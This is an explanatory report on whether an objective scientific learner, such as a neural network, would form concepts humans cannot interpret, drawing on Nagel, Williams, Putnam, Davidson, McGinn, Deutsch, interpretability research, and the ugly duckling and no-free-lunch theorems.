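# Would a truly objective scientific learner have concepts that humans cannot interpret?

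## The question and its terms

An objective learner is an idealised mind or machine whose picture of the world depends as little as possible on any particular observer's senses, interests or history. No such learner exists. Philosophers have long used a similar idea to describe the aim of science. It became practically relevant when engineers began training neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples, on measurements, images and text without telling them which concepts to use. This report asks whether people could understand the concepts such a learner would use if it modelled the world from evidence alone.

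There is a good case for expecting a truly objective scientific learner to have concepts that humans cannot interpret. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) describes a common view of science, that any observer could in principle reproduce its findings, whether human, machine or a civilisation that has never had contact with Earth. So the less a learner's picture of the world depends on its own peculiarities, the more widely others should be able to share it. But human understanding has peculiarities too. People have a primate's eyes, a memory that can hold only a few things at once, and languages that developed around human affairs. If a learner had nothing resembling these traits, there is no obvious reason why it should divide the world into categories we can understand.

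### What "objective" means

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, a set of Tanner lectures at Oxford, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) treats objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand something more objectively, a person steps back from their view of it and forms a new one, which includes the old view among the things to explain. They can then step back from the new view in the same way, so objectivity comes in degrees.

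Nagel describes three steps toward an objective conception of the physical world. First, we notice that our perceptions are caused by things acting on our bodies, which are themselves physical. Second, we notice that the properties that cause our perceptions also affect other objects and continue to exist when nobody perceives them, so their real nature need not resemble how they look or feel. Third, we try to conceive of that nature without any appearances, whether to us or to other creatures. This conception leaves out colours, smells and tastes, and keeps only structure that mathematics can describe.

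Light from a green leaf sets off a response in the eye, but the same light would warm a wall or darken photographic paper in an empty room. A physicist can therefore record how much light the leaf reflects at each wavelength, with a peak near 550 nanometres, without referring to the eye. The record doesn't include how green looks to a person, and a creature with quite different eyes, or none, could produce the same record with its own instruments.

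Nagel refers readers to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called this idea the absolute conception of reality. Hilary Putnam's Gifford lecture *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* quotes Williams's definition, in which we select from all our beliefs those that represent the world as independently as possible of our own perspective. The result is a picture that any investigators might reach, "even if they were very different from us". It would not include green, because many different combinations of reflected light produce a green surface, and it takes something like a human eye to make them look alike. Williams considered "grass is green" a truth from our local perspective and did not deny that we know it, but Martians without our sort of eyes might recognise no such property.

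Putnam rejects the whole distinction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls the prospects of a science without any perspective fairly slim. We can still use the ideal to rank descriptions by how objective they are. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another while its temperature stays the same, so temperature is a more objective notion than hot or cold, even if no notion is perfectly objective.

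Nagel attaches a condition to all this. Creatures with other senses could share our physics so long as they were "rational and numerate", able to follow the mathematics. The three steps remove the need for particular sense organs but not the need for intellectual power. A picture of the world could be free of every trace of human perception and still require more mathematics than any human can manage. The puzzle about the objective learner arises because "open to any observer" may hold for observers with any senses but not for observers with any level of intellect.

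### Concepts inside a neural network

A concept is a reusable distinction that a mind or machine draws among things and uses to predict, explain or act. It does not need its own word. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue. English speakers call both "blue" but can still see the difference. A concept also does not have to make sense to people. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, defines a concept as a unit of information that stays recognisable across different contexts, and treats some concepts as intelligible to humans while others may not be.

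A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a number of its own, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights little by little, over many examples, to improve the network's outputs. Engineers choose this procedure but not what the network learns to distinguish. When training ends, they have a great many numbers and no labels showing which concepts those numbers might represent.

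A pattern in those activations is a representation if it reliably tracks some property of the input and the network uses it in its computation. Both conditions are needed because even a small network contains many patterns. Pierucci and colleagues observe that a network with N possible internal states has 2^N subsets of those states. Three neurons that can only be on or off have 8 states and therefore 256 subsets, most of them arbitrary. If use were not required, arbitrary patterns in even a pocket calculator could count as concepts that humans cannot interpret.

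A feature is a single identifiable unit of representation. The simplest candidate is one neuron. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is high whenever the word "blue" appears and near zero otherwise. If raising or lowering that activation also pushes the network's output towards or away from blue things, researchers can fairly say that the neuron stands for blue. But they have often found neurons that respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated, so many researchers look for features in directions instead. A direction is a fixed, weighted mixture of many neurons' activations, and it can track a single property even where no individual neuron does. Barez and colleagues keep the word "feature" for units that match a concept people can interpret. That usage is too narrow for the present question because it would rule out uninterpretable features by definition.

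Interpretability is the study of what neural networks represent and how they compute, in terms people can understand.

### When does a person understand a machine's concept?

Researchers can locate a feature without understanding it. They can record when it is active, suppress it, and measure how the output changes, yet still be unable to say what distinction it represents. Pierucci and colleagues base their whole proposal on this difference between locating and understanding, but the difference doesn't settle what would count as understanding. Since nobody can inspect another person's understanding directly, it has to be judged by some kind of performance.

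Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest measuring a person's understanding of a machine's concept by how well they can predict when it applies. They write the concept as a function *f* that takes an input *x*, along with the machine's output *y* where that matters, and returns the true value *c*, which is whether the concept applies. The concept may be as familiar as "the machine would refuse this request" or as opaque as "neuron 1383 fires". A person learns about the concept from examples or explanations, then guesses a value, *ĉ*, for each new case. The more often *ĉ* agrees with *c*, the better the person understands the concept. A chess player, for example, would judge whether the machine's concept applies to an unfamiliar position. Where nobody can query the machine for the true value, Kim and colleagues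 use practical results instead, such as whether the player's chess rating goes up.

A fair test needs many new cases where the concept applies and many where it doesn't. If a neuron fires on one input in a thousand, someone who always answers "no" will be right 99.9 per cent of the time without understanding anything. Even a good score doesn't show that the person can explain the concept. Native speakers can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the rule, and a person might apply a machine's concept correctly in the same way. A bad score shows only that this person didn't learn the concept from these lessons in the time given.

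### Four degrees of inaccessibility

People fail to grasp concepts for different reasons, some of them trivial. The mildest is that their language has no word for the concept yet. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which means a certain warmth and cosiness, often in company. Speakers of other languages can have the same thought but must spell it out at length. A new word solves this problem, and people coin words constantly; "doomscroll" is a recent English example. Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin words for machine concepts too, but they caution that a name lets people refer to a concept concisely without necessarily understanding it.

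Other concepts need teaching. Hatcheries want to separate male chicks from females on the day they hatch, when the visible difference is the shape of a bump the size of a pinhead. The psychologist Irving Biederman studied pictures of these bumps, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, then interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million birds and summarized what they learned on a single sheet. It explained where to look and that males have a rounded bump and females a pointed or flat one. Novices scored 60.5 per cent on a set of 18 pictures, and 84 per cent after about a minute with the sheet. A comparison group without the sheet did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals, who had needed a couple of months of practice to reach 95 per cent on live birds, scored 72 per cent on the same pictures, which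 showed many rare and difficult types. The retest used the same 18 pictures in a new order, so it did not strictly test the novices on new examples, though nobody had told them which of their first answers were right. A perception specialist's failure over two decades had looked like strong evidence that the concept was hard, but a single sheet of instructions removed most of the difficulty.

A third possibility is that the concept is too complex to hold in mind without tools. Suppose a fertiliser helps wheat and harms barley, but only in wet soil, and these effects reverse in warm years. Each condition changes the effect of the others, so a person has to consider them all together. Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of such interactions, in a design that made it hard to break the problem into smaller parts. Speed and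 accuracy dropped when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and at five the participants did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005), and one typical comment on the four-variable problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With a pencil or a computer, anyone can still work out what a five-variable rule implies for a given field of barley, but they can't hold the whole rule in mind at once. On the prediction test, people would therefore score higher on such a concept with tools than without them.

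Finally, there may be concepts that no human could grasp. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. What is closed to one species may be open to another. Examples have to come from other animals, because a concept that a writer could explain would not be closed to humans. No amount of training, for instance, will give a dog the concept of a debt, even if it watches its owner pay the electricity bill every month.

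Writers apply the word "alien" loosely across this whole range. Hewitt and colleagues call some concepts of a chess program "alien, but learnable", meaning that strong players did not have them beforehand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the word in a stricter and more useful sense, for concepts that resist effective translation into human terms. They allow that effort, translation or a good explanation will make some unfamiliar machine concepts understandable, but alien concepts threaten interpretability when they matter to the machine's computation. In this sense, a concept is not alien just because humans lack a word for it, have not been taught it, or think differently. Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, conclude that AI systems could have contents quite unlike ours and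 that we could still find ways to communicate with them.

### Lacking our concepts and having concepts beyond us

People often claim both that the objective learner would lack some of our concepts and that it would have concepts we cannot acquire. Notation from Hewitt and colleagues helps separate the two claims. If H is the set of human concepts and M is the set of the machine's, then H−M contains the concepts only humans have, and M−H contains those only the machine has. Either set could be large while the other was empty.

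Nagel's steps bear on H−M because they strip out green, so a learner that had completed them would not use green as a basic category. People could still interpret everything in such a learner's picture of the world, but they would find nothing in it about how leaves look to them. Even this loss might be partial, since a learner that also studied human beings would have to explain why they group certain surfaces together, and could rebuild green as a fact about human eyes. Williams hoped that the absolute conception would help to explain local perspectives in this way. Nagel thought that something would always be left out. In his example, even a very complete objective account of a cockroach's sense of taste would not enable us to know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach.

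That argument does not show that M−H contains any concepts, which would take separate evidence. Even if a concept is in M−H, this means only that people lack it now, not that they could never acquire it. A concept that needs only a name or a lesson belongs to M−H until people learn it. Pierucci and colleagues also distinguish alien concepts from other kinds of strangeness in AI. A machine might far exceed human abilities, pursue goals that nobody intended, or find hypotheses that no research community was likely to think of, all while using concepts that people can understand.

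Nagel gives the example of concepts that physicists will develop five hundred years from now, which we presumably cannot grasp today. If those physicists are humans with brains like ours, we lack only the long teaching needed to understand their concepts. Nagel uses the term "intellectual optimism" for the belief that humans have an open-ended capacity to understand what they have not yet conceived. If that belief is true, no concept of physics is permanently closed to us. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) nevertheless list Nagel, based on a 1986 book, with McGinn, Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor among those who hold that some truths about the universe will remain forever beyond human reach.

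## Could there be concepts that no human mind can grasp?

Philosophers first argued over this question by imagining alien minds. Williams imagined scientists of another species who investigate the world without knowing that humans exist. He thought that if they and we did science well enough, we should ideally end up with the same beliefs, and the best explanation of our agreement would be that this is how things are. Agreement alone would not be enough, since two species might share a belief by accident. In ethics, he thought, even if everyone came to agree about how to live, something other than the way the world is would explain their agreement.

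### Scientists of another species

Putnam reconstructs Williams's reasoning in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. A description of the world before it had observers would need properties such as size, mass and charge, but not "green" or "hot". Animals later evolved without changing any law of physics, so the same vocabulary should also cover the world with observers in it, and any species could arrive at it. If Williams was right, a learner that reached a finished science would have no scientific concept that other able investigators could not share.

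Putnam agrees that no law of physics changed, but he points out that new laws, such as those of supply and demand, appeared alongside the old ones. A physicist could in principle predict the movements of every body in a market, yet nobody can define "demand" in terms of mass and charge. People can buy coffee with coins, a banknote or a tap of a card, and physics has no description that fits all of these and leaves out everything that isn't a purchase. A scientist with only the vocabulary of physics couldn't even ask why a poor harvest raises the price.

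Williams replied with a comparison to eyesight. When Elmer looks down from a hill at Ermintrude, each looks tiny to the other. A plan of their sizes and positions, together with the laws of optics, explains both views. Williams thought the absolute conception could explain colour words, economics and everyday talk in much the same way, as views from somewhere. Putnam objected that physics could at most predict the marks and noises people make. To explain them as views, it would also have to explain what they are views of, and Williams himself thought any attempt to reduce meaning to physics was doomed.

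Putnam (2001), in *Reply to Bernard Williams' 'Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline'*, applies this point to convergence. Two species converge only if they come to believe the same thing. Putnam takes Williams to accept that there is no fact about what anyone believes except relative to some scheme of interpretation. If so, the same holds for whether aliens agree with us. Putnam calls the idea that a single vocabulary could describe the world completely a "metaphysical fantasy". Williams, whom he quotes at length, denied holding that physics gives the ultimate metaphysical truth. He also said that a picture of the world with as little perspective as possible would "not be particularly serviceable" for understanding ourselves, because that takes concepts rooted in our own culture and history. Both therefore allow that a species could share our physics and still have many concepts that we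 lack. For example, an alien economy might follow regularities about kinds of exchange for which we have no word. But neither argument gives any reason to think that we couldn't learn such concepts.

Some concepts are harder for an outsider to learn because using them depends on what people care about. Putnam's example, which draws on the philosophers Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, is "cruel". An observer who had watched people use the word but couldn't imagine the concern behind it could predict that they will call torture cruel. But the observer would be baffled when they describe an apparent kindness as a subtle form of cruelty, or say that a harsh act was not cruel in the circumstances. On the prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose, the observer would do well on the obvious cases and badly on the rest. Splitting "cruel" into a neutral description and a note of disapproval wouldn't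 help, because nobody can give the description without using "cruel" or a synonym.

Williams accepted this too, and he assigned such words, like "green", to a local perspective.

This doesn't make an objective learner's concepts any harder for us to understand. People have the concept of cruelty because they care about suffering and how others cause it. A learner that depended as little as possible on anyone's interests would have little use for value-laden concepts of its own, so it would lack "cruel" just as it would lack "green". It might rebuild this concept too by studying people, if it could model our concerns well enough to predict how we would apply the concept to new cases. A machine with strong interests of its own could have value-laden concepts that baffle us, but it would not be objective.

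Even "green" may be less parochial than Williams supposed. Putnam cites the philosopher Jonathan Westphal, who defines a green surface, roughly, as one that reflects little red light relative to light of other colours. A Martian with suitable instruments could apply that definition without ever seeing anything green. Putnam adds that temperature, like green, covers many different physical arrangements, and no physicist concludes that temperature is unreal. Still, the Martian would have no particular reason to pick out green surfaces from all the others it could define. Having no reason to use a concept is a weaker difference than being unable to understand it, and it may be far more common.

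McGinn, in *Concepts of the Physical World*, doubts that different species could share a wholly objective physics. He argues that if we exclude the senses as subjective, only rationality is left, and it is too general to supply the content of our physical concepts. If he is right, any learner that knows anything about the physical world has a point of view, and its strange concepts may come from an unfamiliar point of view rather than from the lack of one.

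### People who never get past nine

Williams's extraterrestrials differ from us in their senses and habits, but he assumes that they and we are all intelligent enough to complete physics. Nagel drops that assumption in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). In the sixth chapter, he argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive, which he regards as a form of idealism. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that "possibly" is meant broadly. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to think about it but could learn to, so snow counts as possibly conceivable for them. Something is beyond us in Nagel's sense only if grasping it would take mental faculties dramatically better than ours.

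Nagel imagines people with a permanent mental age of nine. The rest of us can conceive things that they cannot, including many mathematical truths that nobody could teach them. He then imagines beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed theirs, and who might conceive things that we never could. The argument does not require such beings to exist. If everyone died tomorrow except the people with a mental age of nine, the truths of advanced mathematics would still be true, though nobody left alive could understand them.

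As Nagel presents it, the idealist's opposing argument is that the idea of something we could never conceive makes no sense. We can state that idea only with general words such as "exists" and "true". We learned those words from cases we can understand, and the idealist holds that they apply only to the specific kinds of things we can conceive.

Nagel replies that general concepts apply to more than the examples we can give of them. Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, traces how Nagel extends the idea from all the things we can't describe to all the things we can't conceive of, and then to all the things humans are "constitutionally incapable of ever conceiving". A nine-year-old can say "grown-ups understand things that I don't" and be right, without being able to name one of those things. A child who will always have a mental age of nine can add "and I never will" and also be right.

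Edward thinks Nagel's argument has a gap. The example of the nine-year-olds explains why most people find it natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding. But the philosophers who reject this belief already know that it is natural, and they think they have reasons strong enough to overrule it. Nagel does not say what those reasons are, so he cannot show that they fail. Edward compares this to answering a determinist by explaining why people find it intuitive to believe in free will.

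He offers a different case of his own. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. They try other positions and find that the child can understand only fairly simple forced mates, and that this will never change. The child has all the concepts that the explanation uses, such as king and move, and understands the general idea that a player can force mate, but can't understand how it works in this game.

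The example shows that a mind can have every concept in an explanation and still not follow it. Superior beings might describe some feature of the world using only concepts we share, and we could still be as lost as the child. Similarly, researchers could identify all of a machine's concepts, find each of them familiar, and still not understand what the machine does with them.

Both thought experiments assume a permanent limit, whereas real nine-year-olds grow up and real chess players improve with practice. The stories show that the idea of a truth beyond a certain kind of mind is coherent. They give no evidence that healthy adult humans have such a limit, or that anything exists beyond it.

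### A language nobody could translate

Nagel named the American philosopher Donald Davidson as one of the idealists he was arguing against. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, examines the claim that different peoples, periods or species might have wholly different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He ties these schemes to languages. If two languages can be translated into each other, their speakers can share a conceptual scheme, so a radically different scheme would require a failure of translation. He then asks whether a language could be completely untranslatable into ours.

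Suppose we meet creatures that exchange elaborate noises that we cannot translate. We need some reason to call the noises a language. To treat a noise as an assertion, we have to credit the creature with a belief and an intention as specific as the sentence, and it is hard to see how we could do that without being able to translate. An intermediate language may not help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian does not translate into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they seemed to tell us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

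Davidson's main argument concerns what could make something a conceptual scheme, other than our being able to translate it. Philosophers have usually given one of two answers. The first is that a scheme organises the world or experience. Davidson replies that we can only organise things that have parts. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be bewildered if told to leave them alone and organise the closet itself. A language that organises the world must therefore sort the things in it, and we can notice that it sorts them differently from our own language only if both languages pick out many of the same things.

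The other answer is that a scheme fits the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would be a largely true one that we can't translate. Davidson doubts that we understand truth apart from translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory must state, in our own language, the condition under which it is true. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Without any translation, we would have no idea what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true.

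Davidson accepts that translation can fail in places. One language may have words that match nothing in another, and we can be clear about such breakdowns "when they are local enough", because the successful translation around them lets us see what is missing. But he denies that these local failures amount to a different conceptual scheme. Suppose a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, goes past and your friend says "Look at that handsome yawl". A yawl looks much the same but has its smaller mast further back. Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" differently from you. You decide between these by assuming that your friend is right about most things, a policy Davidson calls charity. He argues that, in general, no evidence can force us to attribute a difference to concepts instead of beliefs.

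Davidson's argument doesn't apply to Nagel's nine-year-olds. They agree with the adults around them about breakfast, weather and most of the everyday world, so the failure to share mathematics is local. The same goes for many learning machines. If a machine predicts tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, we already share the concepts of rain and millimetres with it. Because of that common ground, we can sensibly suppose that the machine makes its forecast using some distinction we can't translate. The argument allows for a learner with a few alien concepts, but it rules out a learner with only alien concepts, or at least rules out our ever having grounds to believe in one.

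Charity can also mislead interpreters. Interpreters who assume that a stranger is mostly right by their own standards will tend to find familiar concepts. If a neuron is active for nearly everything blue, a researcher may label it "blue" and treat the exceptions as errors, when the network actually draws a slightly different distinction and applies it perfectly. A translation that works nearly all the time is good evidence that two concepts overlap, but it doesn't establish that they are the same.

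Edward uses the chess child to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson claims that any truth that can be stated in another language can also be stated in ours. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that we could understand everything that can be stated in our language. The way to force mate in four moves can be stated in the child's language, but the child can't understand it. So Davidson could be right about translation even if we can't understand some parts of reality.

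### Minds with the wrong equipment

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) defines a property as cognitively closed to a mind if and only if the procedures by which that mind forms concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. He supports the idea mainly with biology. Minds are products of evolution, as bodies are, and they differ in what they can understand. A monkey may understand things that a rat cannot, and humans understand things that a monkey cannot, such as the electron, which is real whether or not a monkey can grasp it. McGinn thinks it would be surprising if evolution had made one species able to understand everything.

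He also describes a mind whose limits we can state exactly. The philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks this is false of humans but that a mind could work this way. Such a mind could not form the concept of an atom, because it could never perceive one. It might wonder why ice melts, but it could never understand why, because the explanation depends on things it cannot think about.

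McGinn argues that humans cannot grasp what makes brains conscious. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain it, since the alternative is a miracle. Introspection doesn't reveal this property, because we don't learn how a pain depends on nerve cells by attending to it. McGinn thinks that looking at the brain can't reveal it either, because the senses present things in space, with shapes, colours and textures, and nothing of this kind could explain why a lump of tissue is conscious.

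That leaves inference from what we perceive, which has taken science far beyond the senses in other cases. McGinn replies that we form theoretical concepts by extending what we observe. We got the idea of a molecule, for instance, by imagining much smaller objects of the same general kind as the ones we see. McGinn argues that we will only ever need further physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain. He concludes that none of our ways of forming concepts leads to the property that explains consciousness.

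On this account, greater intelligence would not help. McGinn says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. A mind that used neither source, and thought about brains and consciousness the way we think about numbers, might find the problem easy. He is not sure that such a mind is possible.

If McGinn is right, though, an objective learner would probably be no better off than we are. McGinn holds that the best explanation of purely physical data never takes us outside the physical. A learner that had only physical measurements of brains would have far more data than any neuroscientist, but it still would not reach the concept that we lack. His most detailed example of a concept closed to humans is therefore a poor example of one that an objective learner would acquire from evidence.

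McGinn also denies that being rational enables a creature to grasp every concept. His example is what echolocation is like for a bat. He thinks people can't grasp this because they lack the right kind of experience, not because it is too complex, since the bat's experience may be quite simple. This is a serious objection to the claim that reason alone can grasp every concept. It has less force against Nagel's claim about sharing physics with other creatures, because physics leaves out what experiences are like.

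Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a later book by McGinn, rejects the comparison with monkeys. He argues that a monkey doesn't understand the answers about electrons, but it doesn't understand the questions either and isn't baffled by them, whereas humans are baffled by consciousness. Dennett also notes that Chomsky and Fodor, who share McGinn's belief in closure, have praised the human ability to parse an unlimited number of sentences. He asks why, if we can understand all the sentences of a language, we couldn't understand the ones that best express the solution to the problem of consciousness.

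McGinn can answer the point about bafflement with his Humean mind, which is puzzled by melting ice and still can't solve the puzzle. Children are often in a similar position for a while. But this answer weakens the argument from biology. No known animal spends its life puzzled by a question whose answer its species can't grasp, so the animal cases that make closure seem ordinary aren't much like our own. Dennett's point about sentences is weaker. Grammar permits sentences far too long for anyone to take in, and Edward's child can parse each sentence about the four moves without seeing how the moves lead to checkmate.

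Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People understand part of the world in the representational sense if they have a coherent and true account of it. They understand a theory in the psychological sense if they grasp it intuitively. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is intuitive but false. Perhaps nobody will ever find it intuitive that a quantum particle can in some sense be in two places at once, yet physicists describe such particles accurately with Schrödinger's equation. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would not be intuitive to humans.

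Intuition has also been a poor guide to what science can reach. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that creatures too small to see could kill a person, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. According to Vlerick and Boudry, anyone who claims that a property is permanently beyond us would have to show that no future science could produce the true theory. They also exclude limits that have nothing to do with our minds. For example, nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but a much cleverer species in our place couldn't either.

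They concede in a footnote that they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything. Their distinction works best in quantum mechanics, where physicists know what most of the symbols stand for, can tell when the equation applies, and can work out what would happen in a new experiment, so they would pass a demanding prediction test. The distinction is less clear for people who had a true theory only as a few billion numbers inside a machine, because they would have an accurate representation but might understand nothing about it.

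### Whether explanation has a limit

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans could eventually understand any explanation. His argument begins with computers. Each early calculating machine could do only certain tasks. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation that any other computing machine could, given the right program and enough time and memory. Later computers are faster, but none can compute anything that Turing's machine could not.

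Deutsch thinks that explanation involves the same kind of jump. In his view, a creature that can create new explanations at all can come to understand anything that any creature can. He calls people "universal explainers". Other minds might think faster or remember more, but we can make up for this with time, notes and computers. He thinks that claiming some explanation is beyond us even with such help is much the same as calling part of the world supernatural.

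His theory directly answers the argument from animals. Monkeys are below the jump and we are above it, so their ignorance of electrons is not evidence about our own limits. The theory also implies that Nagel's people are impossible as described, because if they can create explanations, they could learn the advanced mathematics with enough time and help. Some interpretability researchers similarly bet that everything important in neural networks is understandable.

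However, Deutsch's comparison with computers is not enough to show that humans can grasp every concept. With a pencil and enough paper and time, a person can carry out any program by hand, so if an alien mind were a program, a person could run it on paper. This would show that the person could grasp the alien's concepts only if following every step of a computation amounted to understanding it.

Suppose a small neural network performs a million multiplications for each answer, and a clerk does the same multiplications by hand, one every ten seconds. Working eight hours every day, the clerk would need nearly a year to process a single input, but the answer would match the network's exactly. The clerk would score 100 per cent on Kim and colleagues' prediction test and might still have no idea what the network's concept was.

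The philosopher John Searle described a similar case in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he writes answers that Chinese speakers take for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that the man still understands no Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man himself doesn't know what the characters mean.

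So the prediction test must also require that the person doesn't simply repeat the machine's own computation, because understanding should save work. To add up the numbers from 1 to 100, one person might do 99 additions and get 5,050. Another might notice that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are fifty such pairs, which gives the same total. Only the second person can go straight on to the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which is 500 pairs of 1,001, or 500,500, and say how the method changes if the list starts at 11. Similarly, someone who understands a machine's concept should be able to predict the machine's behaviour with less work than running it, and to work out what would change if the input were different.

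Deutsch would accept much of this. He distinguishes explaining something from predicting it, and his claim is about explanation. But Turing's result doesn't show that people can break any explanation into parts small enough for a human mind and put them back together as something a human can use, so Deutsch's claim requires him to assume it.

People often combine several variables into one idea. "Acceleration" combines distance and time, and a student who has mastered it can use it in a law of motion without thinking about the parts. Halford and colleagues tested academics on problems that made this kind of combining difficult. In ordinary life, the academics might have combined two of the five variables and had only four to think about.

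Some rules are impossible to shorten like this. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Suppose a rule assigns a yes or a no to each combination, and someone chose each answer by tossing a coin. A mind with a large enough memory could know the whole rule, which no human could do. But it would know only a long list, with no explanation that we had missed.

The difficult cases for Deutsch lie between these extremes, where a rule has a real pattern but its shortest explanation runs to thousands of pages. He would treat the length as a matter of time and memory, since a reader could check each page, as a mathematician checks a long proof, over as many years as necessary. But more time and memory might not bring understanding. Edward's child had a board, plenty of help and only four moves to follow, and never saw why they led to checkmate.

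## A learner with no starting assumptions

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. A learner without any bias could not learn anything, and it would have no reason to use one concept instead of another. Yet it seems that an objective learner should have no bias, because if a learner favours some patterns before seeing any evidence, its picture of the world depends partly on the learner. We might hope to remove that part, as Nagel's three steps remove colours and smells, but removing all bias would make learning impossible.

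### Why similarity needs a choice of properties

Suppose a learner has to compare two swans and a duckling, and has no view about which properties matter. It gives equal weight to every possible group of these birds, and measures how similar two birds are by counting the groups they share. There are eight groups: the empty group, three single birds, three pairs, and all three birds together. The two swans share two groups, their own pair and the group of all three. Each swan also shares two groups with the duckling, their pair and the group of all three. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

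The same holds for any number of birds, n. Each bird is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^n groups. A group that contains two particular birds can include or leave out each of the other n−2 birds, so any two birds share 2^(n−2) groups. With ten birds, every pair shares 256 groups out of 1,024. This is the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969.

The two swans come out more alike than a swan and the duckling only because someone has chosen which properties count. Most people will say that "white" is a real property and "either the first swan or the duckling" is not. They may be right, but keeping the first and discarding the second is still a choice. Keeping only the simple properties doesn't avoid the choice either, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s.

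Goodman invented a property called "grue". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) defines a thing as grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that the next emerald will be green and the second that it will be blue.

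Grue seems more complicated than green only because we start from green and blue, so our definition of grue has to mention observation. Let "bleen" mean blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if observed, bleen if not", and green would seem contrived to them. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from logic and language, and proves a general theorem that covers both.

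Still, grue is easy to understand. A person can learn it from one sentence and then say whether it applies to any given stone, so they would pass the prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose. A strange bias therefore doesn't by itself make a learner's concepts uninterpretable, since a learner that preferred grue to green would make forecasts we find absurd using a concept we understand.

### No free lunch

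The no-free-lunch theorems of computer science support a similar point about prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty, going only by the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. One rule is to always guess "tasty". Another is to guess that each day will be like the day before, and another is to guess the opposite. Every rule gets all three days right in exactly one history, makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each rule is wrong half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

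This average counts all eight histories equally. Whatever the first two bowls were like, one of the two remaining histories has a tasty third bowl and the other does not, so the first two bowls give no evidence about the third. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that he gave no good reason to weight all situations equally, and that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They defend the weaker claim that any rule that uses only data does badly in some situation where another such rule does well.

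Even careful scientific practice depends on a bias. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, holding back part of their data and keeping the method that best predicts the held-back part. Logic alone does not make this better than keeping the method that predicts it worst. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), scientists' preference for cross-validation must reflect some assumption about which patterns the world is likely to contain. That assumption may well be true. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure.

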